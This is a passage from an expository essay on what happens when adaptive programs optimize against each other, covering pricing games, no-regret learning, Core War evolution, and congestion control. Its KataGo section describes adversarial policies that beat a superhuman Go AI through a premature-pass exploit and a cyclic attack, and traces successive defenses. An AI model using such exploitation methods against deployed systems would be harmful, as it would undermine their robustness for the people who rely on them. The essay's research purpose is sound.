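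The price cycle doesn't meet that last condition. A seller at 10 whose rival charges 9 does best by cutting to 8, but would also gain by matching the rival at 9, which is off the cycle. Whether the cycle is stable under these two dynamics therefore depends on the exact payoffs, and determining this would require the full test.

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) examines how typical cycles are in two-player games with random payoffs. For each game, it counts the moves that lie on best-response cycles, C, and the equilibria in which neither player randomizes, n₁. It uses C/(C + n₁) as a rough prediction of how often learning will fail to converge. The prediction for the price game is 1, because that game has cycles and no such equilibrium.

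They then simulated six learning rules on 1,000 games with 20 moves per player, running each game from 100 starting points. The rules included fictitious play, reinforcement learning, and one in which players try to anticipate each other's learning. For every rule, the prediction accounted for more than 75% of the variation in non-convergence (measured by weighted R-squared). It overestimated non-convergence for fictitious play, which often reached equilibria in which players randomize their moves. Some games without any cycle also failed to converge, so the absence of cycles makes convergence more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

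Best-response cycles became more common as games grew larger and more competitive. With 10 moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, 97.3% of games had at least one.

*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) gives exact formulas for several types of random game. When both players always receive the same payoff, a game with 10 choices each has an average of 5.3 equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and best responses never cycle. When the payoffs are independent, the average is one such equilibrium, and about 37% of large games have none. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the average for 10 choices is about 0.0001, so almost every such game cycles. In the independent and fully competitive types, the length of the longest cycle grows in proportion to the square root of the number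 of choices. With a million possible programs, that cycle would take on the order of a thousand moves, and the programs' owners might never notice the repetition.

Even a little common interest between players can lead best responses to an equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues cite a result for games in which the two players' payoffs coincide with probability p and are otherwise independent. For any p above zero, best responses in large games reach an equilibrium with high probability. They also report that in large random games with many players, taking turns in a fixed order rarely leads to an equilibrium even when one exists, but a random order usually does.

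These percentages describe random tables of numbers, but software is not random. Similar schedulers usually perform similarly, and protocol designers often try to align users' interests. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may be special, and draw a comparison with ecology. Robert May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time, and ecologists are still studying why. I would not read the 2.7% as an estimate for network protocols or prices, but it does suggest that anyone who expects a large competitive system to settle should have a specific reason, such as a potential.

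### Why no learning rule always reaches equilibrium

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, no rule in a large class leads the players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The class includes any rule that updates the players' probabilities for each choice based on their current probabilities, provided that it is deterministic, continuous and has no memory of earlier play.

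The paper's main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The game is degenerate, meaning almost any small change to the payoffs would destroy this structure. For games that are not degenerate, the same paper constructs a rule that leads to equilibrium, but setting up the rule may take exponential time. Accepting approximate equilibria only partly solves the problem. For one family of games with payoffs from 0 to 1, no such rule converges even to choices within about 0.09 of a best response, and small changes to the payoffs do not remove this failure.

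The theorem doesn't directly cover the searches that engineers now run. AlphaEvolve, for example, has memory in its database and randomness in its language model's edits. Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules reach approximate equilibria. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence for automated searches, but it gives no reason to expect it.

Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. This limit applies even to someone who knows all the payoffs and controls both players, and separate owners who know only their own payoffs are in a worse position.

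### What no-regret learning guarantees

Computer scientists have responded by asking for less. Hartline (2026) reviews this work in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A player's regret after n rounds is

(total payoff of the best single choice − actual total payoff) / n,

where "best" means best in hindsight, against what the others actually did. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks toward zero as n grows, whatever the others do.

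Such an algorithm has to randomize, because an opponent who can predict every move can make every move a bad one. A simple example is exponential weights, which chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its past total payoff. With k options, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret is at most

2h√(ln k / n).

In the price game there are 10 prices and the highest possible profit is 54. After 10,000 rounds, a seller using this algorithm would be at most 1.64 per round behind the best fixed price, assuming the seller learns after each round what every price would have earned. If the seller sees only its own profit, a related algorithm guarantees a gap of at most 6.8 per round.

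The guarantee is useful because it requires no knowledge of the rival. But regret also assumes a fixed background. It measures how much more another price would have earned if the rival's prices had stayed the same, although the rival would often have reacted.

In the price game, when the sellers take turns, A charges 10, 8, 8 and 10 over the cycle while B charges 9, 9, 7 and 7. Against B's prices, A's best fixed price is 9, which would have averaged 40.5 instead of 40, so A's regret is only 0.5. B's is 1.5. The sellers make the most money when both stay at 10, but they also have their highest regret there, 4 each, because a price of 9 would have earned 54 against a rival who stayed at 10.

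When every player has vanishing regret, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint choices in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice while the others kept to the pattern. The condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium and concerns long-run frequencies. Hartline gives an example in which two players cycle forever through the six untied outcomes of a version of rock-paper-scissors, so the frequencies converge even though the play never settles.

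Having no swap regret is a stronger standard. A player meets it if it could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. The standard matters when an opponent optimizes against the learner. Exponential weights responds to long-run totals, so a rival can exploit it by behaving one way until the totals are lopsided and then switching. In one of Hartline's examples, a rival that committed to any constant mix of actions could earn at most 0 per round, but by switching halfway it averaged about 1. If the learner has no swap regret, no such scheme can give the rival a lasting advantage over its best constant mix.

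The stronger standard also protects buyers if both sellers meet it. In the pricing models that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss, average prices converge to the competitive level when neither seller has swap regret. Vanishing ordinary regret does not guarantee this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined (2025)* gives an example in which both sellers' ordinary regret vanishes and they still charge high prices.

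Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that many common algorithms, including exponential weights, nevertheless lead to competitive prices when both sellers use them in the simplest price game, where the cheaper seller takes the whole market. The number of rounds in their theorem grows like k³ᵏ for k price levels, which is about 10⁷⁸ for 20 levels. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it within any realistic period.

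### High prices without threats

If two learners tend toward competitive prices, that still leaves the case where a learner faces a seller who optimizes against it. A new entrant is much like that seller when its evaluator contains the incumbent's actual software.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analyze two sellers with no costs and no limits on supply. In each round, a buyer buys one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Prices are multiples of 1/k, with k at least 20. In a single round, no equilibrium involves a price above 2/k, so competitive prices are close to zero when k is large. One seller, the learner, installs any no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimizer, then looks for a strategy that earns well against it over many rounds. They prove that if the optimizer does at least as well as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction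 of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price steps are.

The case of uniformly random prices shows why. With very small steps, a learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner comes to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. The optimizer makes the sale whenever its random price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price. The optimizer makes no threat, since its prices do not depend on what the learner does.

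Any no-regret learner shares in the optimizer's gains. If the optimizer earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. If the learner had charged c/2 in every round, it would have won at least half the sale in each of those rounds, earning an average of at least c²/8. Because it has no regret, it must earn nearly that much or more.

These guaranteed amounts are small, but the optimizer can do much better than uniform prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues numerically computed the best fixed distribution for price grids with up to 200 levels and found that each seller earns about 1/e, or 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price.

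A short calculation gives the same figure in the limit of small steps. Suppose the optimizer charges more than p with probability 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e up to 1, and charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. The learner then earns p · 1/(ep) = 1/e at any price in that range, and the optimizer can adjust its prices slightly to make the learner prefer the top of the range. With the learner just below 1, the optimizer makes the sale in the other 63% of rounds, and its average revenue is also 1/e. The learner has a reason to keep its price high because the optimizer chooses to charge too much to make the sale in more than a third of rounds.

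If the learner has no swap regret, the pair of strategies is also an approximate Nash equilibrium among all pricing algorithms. Neither seller could get a lasting increase in profit per round by switching to another algorithm, including one that uses threats.

The assumptions are fairly strong. There are only two sellers, each observes the other's price distribution, and total demand stays the same however high the price. The result extends to a model where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, if customers are sensitive enough to price. The horizon must also be long, and in the sequential version the learner must keep the same algorithm while the optimizer adapts to it.

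Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether to call this outcome collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include it. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires at least two complicit parties, and that here the learner is competing properly and only the optimizer is not. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* adds that a regulator who checked both sellers for swap regret would catch the optimizer. In the example above, the optimizer's regret is about 0.63 per round, because it could have undercut the learner's price of nearly 1 in every round.

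Hartline's objection to the word seems right, since the learner does nothing that an honest seller would avoid. It makes no difference to the buyer whether a seller is manipulative or simply sets prices badly. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell the two apart, and he thinks regulation would have to cover both.

The result also shows that an evaluator can keep the learner "fixed" in two ways. It could use a recording of the learner's past prices, and the optimizer's best response would be to undercut them. It could instead run the learner's unchanged software, which can react to the optimizer's prices, so the best response would be to keep prices high. The second test is more realistic, and it would lead the optimizer to a result that is better for both sellers and worse for the buyer.

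### Which game it is, and how fast the players move

All these results start from known payoffs, and an owner rarely knows a rival's. Small differences in payoffs can put a system in a different class. If each seller in the price game could supply only 5 units, neither would gain from undercutting, and both would charge 10 in equilibrium. With 6 units each, their prices would cycle, and with 10 units each, they would undercut one another until the price reached 1 or 2. A search against a rival fixed at 10 returns a price of 9 whether each seller can supply 6 units or 10, so the owner can't tell from the result whether prices will recover or collapse.

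The outcome can also depend on how quickly real parties respond, which theory does little to predict. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) examines a family of learning rules in games with two players and two choices each. When the best responses form a cycle and players adapt quickly, play keeps cycling or becomes chaotic. When players forget past results quickly or respond only weakly to differences in payoff, play settles on a random mixture of choices, which may be far from the equilibrium. Two firms that respond slowly might therefore look stable for years, then begin to cycle after both automate their searches, even though the market itself has not changed.

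Differences in speed also affect who benefits. Suppose B now replies to every price change at once, while A reconsiders only occasionally. When A charges 10, B charges 9 and earns 54 to A's 40. When A moves to 8, B moves to 7 and earns 42 to A's 32. Over time B averages 48 and A averages 36, compared with 43.5 and 40 when they moved at the same pace. B's original forecast of 54 is still too high, but the error shrinks as B's searches become faster relative to A's.

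## Tournaments of competing programs and game-playing agents

In the price game, each seller has ten sensible choices, so a person can work out every best response by hand. There are too many possible programs to do the same for them, so researchers let programs play each other, add newly optimized ones and record which beats which. Some of these experiments keep the opponents fixed during a search, and others let them change.

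### Prisoner's dilemma strategies evolved in two ways

Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, used the same search method to evolve strategies against a fixed set of opponents and against each other. The game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but players who keep meeting can reward and punish each other. Axelrod had already held two tournaments of computer programs for this game, the second with 62 entries. TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

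Axelrod wrote each strategy as a list of 70 letters, C or D, to search for better ones. Sixty-four letters give the next move after each possible history of the last three rounds, and six supply an imaginary history for the start of the game. There are about 10²¹ such lists. Each generation had 20 strategies, and the more successful ones had more offspring. Each offspring's list combined parts of its two parents' lists, with a few letters changed at random.

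The first set-up had a fixed background of eight tournament entries. Strategies' scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in their average scores against the whole field. In 40 runs of 50 generations each, most populations evolved strategies that resembled TIT FOR TAT and did about as well. TIT FOR TAT scores 428 in this environment, where a game lasts 151 moves and constant mutual cooperation would earn 453. In 11 of the runs, however, the median strategy scored at least 450. These strategies defected on the first move and used the opponent's reaction to judge whether they could exploit it. They exploited one of the eight entries and lost some cooperation with two others, but overall they gained more than they lost.

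Axelrod did not think these strategies were better than TIT FOR TAT, and he thought they would probably do badly elsewhere. If successful entries became more common and unsuccessful ones rarer, the entry these strategies exploited would gradually disappear, and they would lose their advantage.

In the second set-up, each strategy played the 19 others in its own generation, so the opponents evolved too. Axelrod ran this ten times. Cooperation fell at first, because few strategies responded to what the other player did, and defection is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread. They did very well with each other, and constant defectors could not exploit them for long. Average scores then rose again.

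In those first generations, the average score fell even though selection favored the best scorers. Against a fixed background, this can happen only if the search itself goes wrong. The early trend also poorly predicted the later one, so an experimenter who stopped after ten generations would have been wrong about where mutual adaptation leads.

### A separate search for each of 294 opponents

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied the same contrast with a language model doing the search. They used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The simulator places the warriors at random in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and runs one instruction from each in turn. Warriors can overwrite each other because the memory holds code and data together. The DAT instruction ends any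 process that executes it, and a warrior is eliminated when it has no processes left. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some make many copies of themselves, and some scan for an enemy before attacking.

In a battle of N warriors over T time steps, the fitness of warrior i is

Fitness(i) = Σ_τ (N/T) · Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ),

where Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if warrior i is still alive at step τ and 0 if not. The survivors at each step share N/T equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes the other after 20,000. Each gets 0.25 for the first quarter of the battle, and the survivor gets another 1.5 for the rest, so the final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. The formula therefore rewards survival, and it rewards crashing the others early.

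The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, acts as the mutation operator: it receives an existing warrior and a short manual for Redcode, the game's programming language, and returns a modified warrior. The prompt does not include battle results. The search sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and a new warrior replaces another only if it falls in the same grid cell and has higher fitness. When Kumar and colleagues removed the grid and kept only the best warrior, the search performed significantly worse.

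The first experiment consisted of one 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But on average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. The searches did produce some general strength, since warriors that the model wrote without any search beat just 1.7%, but most of what each search found was specific to its one opponent. Judged only by the search scores, almost all of the evolved warriors would have looked strong.

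### Optimizing against a growing history

The second experiment ran the search in rounds. Round t looks for

wₜ = argmax_w E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁})],

the warrior with the highest expected fitness in a battle against all the earlier champions at once. Kumar and colleagues did this from 96 different human-written starting warriors. They also varied the history length K, the number of recent champions that each new warrior has to face.

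A warrior's generality was the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied. It had met none of them during the search, except possibly its starting opponent. Average generality rose over the rounds for every K. One of the better warriors beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%. Warriors from different starting points also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code remained as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

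Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, meaning sets of three champions in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. There were 77% fewer cycles with a history length of K = 10 than with K = 1. The method should produce some reduction, because if every champion beat all its predecessors, the latest of any three would beat the other two and no cycle could exist. The remaining cycles must come from champions that lost to a predecessor one-on-one, perhaps because the search had scored them in a battle with many warriors.

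So I would not take the 77% as a forecast for rival owners. It shows what one experimenter can achieve by keeping old opponents in the test. A firm that optimizes only against its competitors' current software corresponds to K = 1, and it has little obvious reason to test against programs that nobody runs any more.

The older warriors also never re-adapt. When a new champion beats w₃, nobody looks for an improved w₃ in reply. Each new champion also matters less as the list grows, making up half the opposition in round 2 but a tenth of it in round 10, so the method itself causes part of the settling down within a run. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest that future work could let many programs evolve together.

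### Adding champions to the evaluator

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, applied a similar idea to much longer programs. Their system, FAMOU, evolves strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines for a capture-the-flag game at sea between two teams of three. The evaluator scores a candidate c by

F(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · metric(c, oᵢ),

where oᵢ is an opponent in the pool, wᵢ is its weight, and the metric is the win rate or the number of points scored. Each new champion joins the pool with a high weight. FAMOU also doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion does worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, for example, the hardest one would go from 20% of the score to 40%, and the other four would drop to 15% each.

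A third change reduces noise in the scores. FAMOU plays 20 games per opponent before it confirms a champion, because Li and colleagues found that scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation (0.11) with scores from 20 to 40 games.

FAMOU was compared with two other systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which keep the opponent pool fixed. Each ran three times for 400 iterations with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Against five opponents from the original pool, ShinkaEvolve's strategies did best, winning 78.0% of games to FAMOU's 74.3%. Against five opponents that none of the searches had used, the win rate fell to 34.2% for ShinkaEvolve and 61.7% for FAMOU, while OpenEvolve's was 31.2%.

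It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the growing pool. Li and colleagues tested FAMOU with its mechanisms removed one at a time, but they ran these tests with a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and measured the results with a score that combines win rate and winning margin.

| Version of FAMOU | Combined score | p-value for difference from full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.521 | – |
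| Without new champions in the pool | 0.450 | 0.084 |
| Without extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Without 20-game evaluation | 0.385 | 0.002 |
| Without all three | 0.432 | 0.020 |

Each reduced version ran only once. Three runs of the full version with Gemini had a standard deviation of 0.108, larger than the loss from removing the champions. Oddly, removing all three mechanisms hurt performance less than removing only the 20-game evaluation. More accurate scoring might explain much of FAMOU's advantage. So might extra computing time, because the comparison equalized iterations but not computation.

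The five unseen opponents were handwritten and did not change either, so this tested performance against a different fixed background. A contest at the AAMAS 2026 conference was a harder test, with strategies from other teams. FAMOU's entry came first in the round-robin on physical hardware and third in simulation. Still, none of these opponents had been optimized specifically against it.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

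Go programs have faced new systems optimized against them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and it plays better the more positions it searches. Its users call this number visits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but could not see the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

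The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and ran the attack again. The new attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above the level of the best humans.

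The attacker otherwise played so badly that even amateurs could beat it. This creates a three-way cycle like those in Core War, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur and the amateur beats the attacker. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among strong players of games like Go.

In game theory, a system's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by being optimized against it. Any one attack gives only a lower bound, because a better attacker may exist. KataGo was highly exploitable even though it had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU days against itself, an opponent that improved as it did. Training against opponents that adapt evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. The opponents must also be varied enough to reveal the system's weaknesses, and a copy of KataGo has the same blind spots as the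 original.

### Defenses and new attacks

After the cyclic attack became known, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two of their own by training new attackers against each defended program.

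| Defense | New attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Further positions added (May 2024) | Larger cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
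| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of neural network | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The developer's defense shows how a score against a fixed background goes out of date. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the defended program, using 8% as much computing power as the defense took, and its win rate rose to 92%. They also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from these attacks to the training in February 2024, but a larger version of the cyclic attack beat the resulting program.

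For their own first defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the new defender. Unlike in *Digital Red Queen*, both sides adapted. With enough search, each defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against, including those from earlier rounds, and most attackers still beat the older defenders. Both sides therefore made cumulative progress, but the final defender, which could handle the first eight attackers, still lost to the ninth and to a new attacker that took less than 5% as much compute to train.

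The last defense replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The transformer had the weakness too, and even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

These defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar result for the December 2023 network, against which the cyclic attacker's win rate dropped from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Developing a new attack takes little computing power compared with training a Go program, but during the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could perhaps become fully robust by training on a large enough collection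 of attacks, if someone found a way to generate them with less computing power.

KataGo has since moved to a transformer-based design that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Its strength in ordinary play also has limits. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. It remains unclear whether the cyclic attack still works, since Shin won the deciding game by playing safely for territory and there appears to be no published attempt to train a new attacker against the transformer networks. The 2024 results are reason to doubt that a new architecture would be enough to stop the attack.

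*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applies a similar contest to robotics, changing both attack and defense programs in every generation for a simulated car and a simulated walking robot. New attacks defeated earlier defenses, new defenses partly reversed the losses, and a few failures persisted. In generations five and six, the attackers began to target the new defense itself. The experiment included only one eight-generation run per robot, too few to estimate how often this would happen.

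### Exact replays and zero-sum scores

Tournaments have an advantage over almost every other kind of evidence about mutual adaptation because experimenters can bring back old opponents. A firm, by contrast, cannot test this year's pricing rule in the market of three years ago. Tseng and colleagues played all their attackers against all their defenders, including pairs from different rounds, which let them tell cumulative progress from a cycle. Experimenters can also play enough games to separate a real advantage from luck, though this can take a long time. Each full test in the FAMOU experiments took about ten hours.

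The main limitation of these tournaments is that their scores divide a fixed total among the players, so they can't measure a gain or loss shared by everyone. If all Go players switched to a better program, they would still win half their games on average. The total fitness in Core War is also fixed as long as one warrior survives. When ten applications all opened a second connection, they gained no throughput and had to resend far more data. A win rate would reflect the lack of gain but not the extra data resent.

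Two players dividing a fixed total also cannot both gain by cooperating, so Go cannot be used to test whether adaptive programs learn to cooperate or collude. The prisoner's dilemma can, and some markets have the same structure. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier price game can charge only 9 or 10. Each earns 50 if both charge 10 and 45 if both charge 9. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 54 and the other earns 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 10 counts as cooperation. Two sellers using TIT FOR TAT would both charge 10 indefinitely. This would be a success under Axelrod's scoring, which counts only the sellers' payoffs and leaves out the buyers, who pay the higher price.

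## Controlled experiments on shared networks

Network experiments can measure the shared gains and losses that a win rate leaves out. Senders compete for a link's fixed capacity, but together they also determine how long packets wait and how many get lost. Delay and loss can improve or worsen for everyone at once. Researchers can build a small network in a laboratory and measure the results with any share of senders using the new algorithm, from none to all.

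### How CUBIC and BBR work

A sender on the Internet can judge how fast a link is and how many others use it only from the acknowledgments that the receiver sends back. When the senders together exceed the link's capacity, packets wait in a buffer, and the router drops any that arrive while the buffer is full. Congestion control tries to limit this by adjusting the amount of data in flight, meaning data sent but not yet acknowledged. This amount is usually measured against the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which is the link's capacity multiplied by the round-trip time when the buffer is empty. For a 100 Mb/s link and a round trip of 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes, or about 333 full-sized packets. The link is idle some of the time if less than one BDP is in flight, and any data beyond one BDP waits in the buffer.

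CUBIC, for many years the default algorithm in Linux, responds to lost packets. After a loss it cuts its window, the limit on data in flight, by 30%. After t seconds without another loss, the window in packets is

W(t) = 0.4(t − K)³ + W_max, where K = ∛(0.75·W_max).

W_max is the window just before the loss, and K is the time the window takes to return to W_max. For example, a window of 333 packets drops to 233 and takes 6.3 seconds to recover. The window then grows faster and faster until the buffer overflows again, so CUBIC tends to keep buffers fairly full.

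BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, is designed to avoid filling the buffer. It estimates the link's available bandwidth and the round-trip time when there is no queue, and sends at about the estimated rate. In every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster for one, to check for spare capacity, and 25% slower for another, to clear any queue this caused. Every ten seconds it also cuts its data in flight to four packets for about 200 milliseconds, to drain the buffer and measure the round-trip time again. At other times it allows up to twice its estimate of the BDP in flight. The original version mostly ignores lost packets, so it keeps sending when CUBIC backs off. Google released a second version in 2019 and a third in 2023, both of which respond to loss.

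### Protocols designed with and without a rival

In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) measured how much it matters whether an automated search includes the incumbents. They used Remy, a tool that designs congestion-control protocols. Remy simulates a candidate on a set of training networks and refines its rules to maximize the sum, over all connections, of

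log(throughput) − δ·log(delay),

where δ is the weight on delay. Because of the logarithms, halving one connection's throughput is worthwhile if this more than doubles another's. Most designs took about a year of processor time, or five days on an 80-core machine.

Remy designed two protocols for a link of about 10 Mb/s with two senders. For the "TCP-naive" protocol, both senders in training always ran the candidate. For the "TCP-aware" protocol, in half of the training, one sender ran the candidate and the other ran an imitation of NewReno, an older version of TCP. The researchers then tested both protocols in a different simulator.

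When each protocol shared the link only with copies of itself, the naive one had 55% less queueing delay than the aware one and about the same throughput. Against NewReno, the naive protocol couldn't get its fair share of the link, but the aware one did. The aware protocol had 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the naive one, and NewReno's packets waited less too. In a test where the TCP sender was active for only five seconds, the aware protocol had longer queues than the naive one when TCP was inactive but shorter queues when it was active, so the aware protocol was not simply more aggressive.

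The evaluator tested the naive protocol only at an adoption share of 1, which is the opposite mistake from assuming a fixed background. The protocol's good score would have been accurate if everyone had switched to it on the same day, but Sivaraman and colleagues note that the Internet last had such a switch in 1983.

They also measured the cost of getting other things wrong:

- A protocol designed for links from 1 to 1,000 Mb/s came within 3% of the throughput of one designed for exactly the speeds in the test, although its queueing delay was 46% higher.
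- A protocol designed for a network with one bottleneck had 17% less throughput on a network with two than a protocol designed for both.
- A protocol designed for one or two senders caused long queues or repeated losses when 100 senders shared the link.

In these simulations, a rough model of the links was usually good enough, but a wrong model of the other senders hurt performance. The comparison covers only one design tool and very simple networks, and the tests with TCP had at most two senders. Still, it suggests that making a simulator's traffic more realistic might often help more than making its hardware more realistic.

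### Improvements that penalize the first user

The naive protocol had a problem already known from TCP Vegas, a 1990s protocol that tries to keep queues short. Vegas works well when all traffic uses it but loses bandwidth to ordinary TCP, which Sivaraman and colleagues say contributed to its lack of adoption. Anyone who switched to Vegas alone would have been worse off, even though everyone might have been better off if they had all switched.

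Spang and colleagues found the same pattern with pacing, in which a sender spaces its packets evenly instead of sending them in bursts. They used the laboratory link from their test of applications with one or two connections. Whenever paced and unpaced connections shared the link, the paced ones had 50% lower throughput and essentially the same share of retransmissions. An engineer who ran an A/B test with any mix of the two would probably have rejected pacing. But when all ten connections used it, throughput was the same as when none did, and retransmissions fell sharply.

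Opening a second connection had the opposite pattern. It helped the first users, but once everyone did it, the only effect was more retransmissions. An evaluator that tests a lone candidate for throughput would therefore accept the harmful change and reject the useful one. A search that scores thousands of candidates this way could turn that single error into a steady bias toward programs that take bandwidth from others.

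### An advantage that reverses

Whether CUBIC or BBR appeared better depended on how many connections used each, whereas the comparisons for pacing and second connections favored the same option at every adoption share. Spang and colleagues ran ten long-lived connections on their link and varied how many used BBR. An algorithm appeared to deliver 150% higher throughput when a few connections used it, but 75% lower throughput when most did. When all ten used the same algorithm, throughput was the same with either one.

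A network operator that ran CUBIC and tested BBR on 10% of its traffic would have seen a huge improvement, as would one that ran BBR and tested CUBIC on 10%. If both had acted on their results, they would have swapped algorithms without improving performance.

As a simplified example, suppose ten connections share a 100 Mb/s link, and the ones using BBR take a combined 40 Mb/s as long as at least one connection uses CUBIC.

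| Connections with BBR | Each BBR connection gets (Mb/s) | Each CUBIC connection gets (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

The first connection to switch from CUBIC to BBR increases its throughput from 10 to 40. Once four have switched, a fifth would drop from 10 to 8 by switching, and one of the four would drop from 10 to 8.6 by returning to CUBIC. Four connections using BBR and six using CUBIC is therefore a Nash equilibrium. All ten using BBR is not an equilibrium, because a single connection that returned to CUBIC would get 60.

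Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, gave a more general argument that needs only two facts. When few connections use BBR, each gets more than an equal share of the link. When all of them use it, their average is exactly an equal share, because nothing else is on the link. As the number of BBR connections rises, their average throughput therefore starts above the equal share and ends at it. If it stays above until the end, every remaining CUBIC user has a reason to switch, and everyone ends up with BBR. If it crosses the equal share earlier, the crossing is an equilibrium with a mixture of BBR and CUBIC. If there is only one crossing and it falls between two whole numbers of BBR connections, one of those numbers is an equilibrium.

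### Why the buffer decides the mixture

Mishra and colleagues also built a model that predicts where the crossing is. It starts from the pause BBR makes every ten seconds to empty the buffer. If CUBIC packets remain there, BBR overestimates the round-trip time for an empty buffer. Because BBR keeps twice its estimated BDP in flight, the actual round-trip time settles at twice this overestimate.

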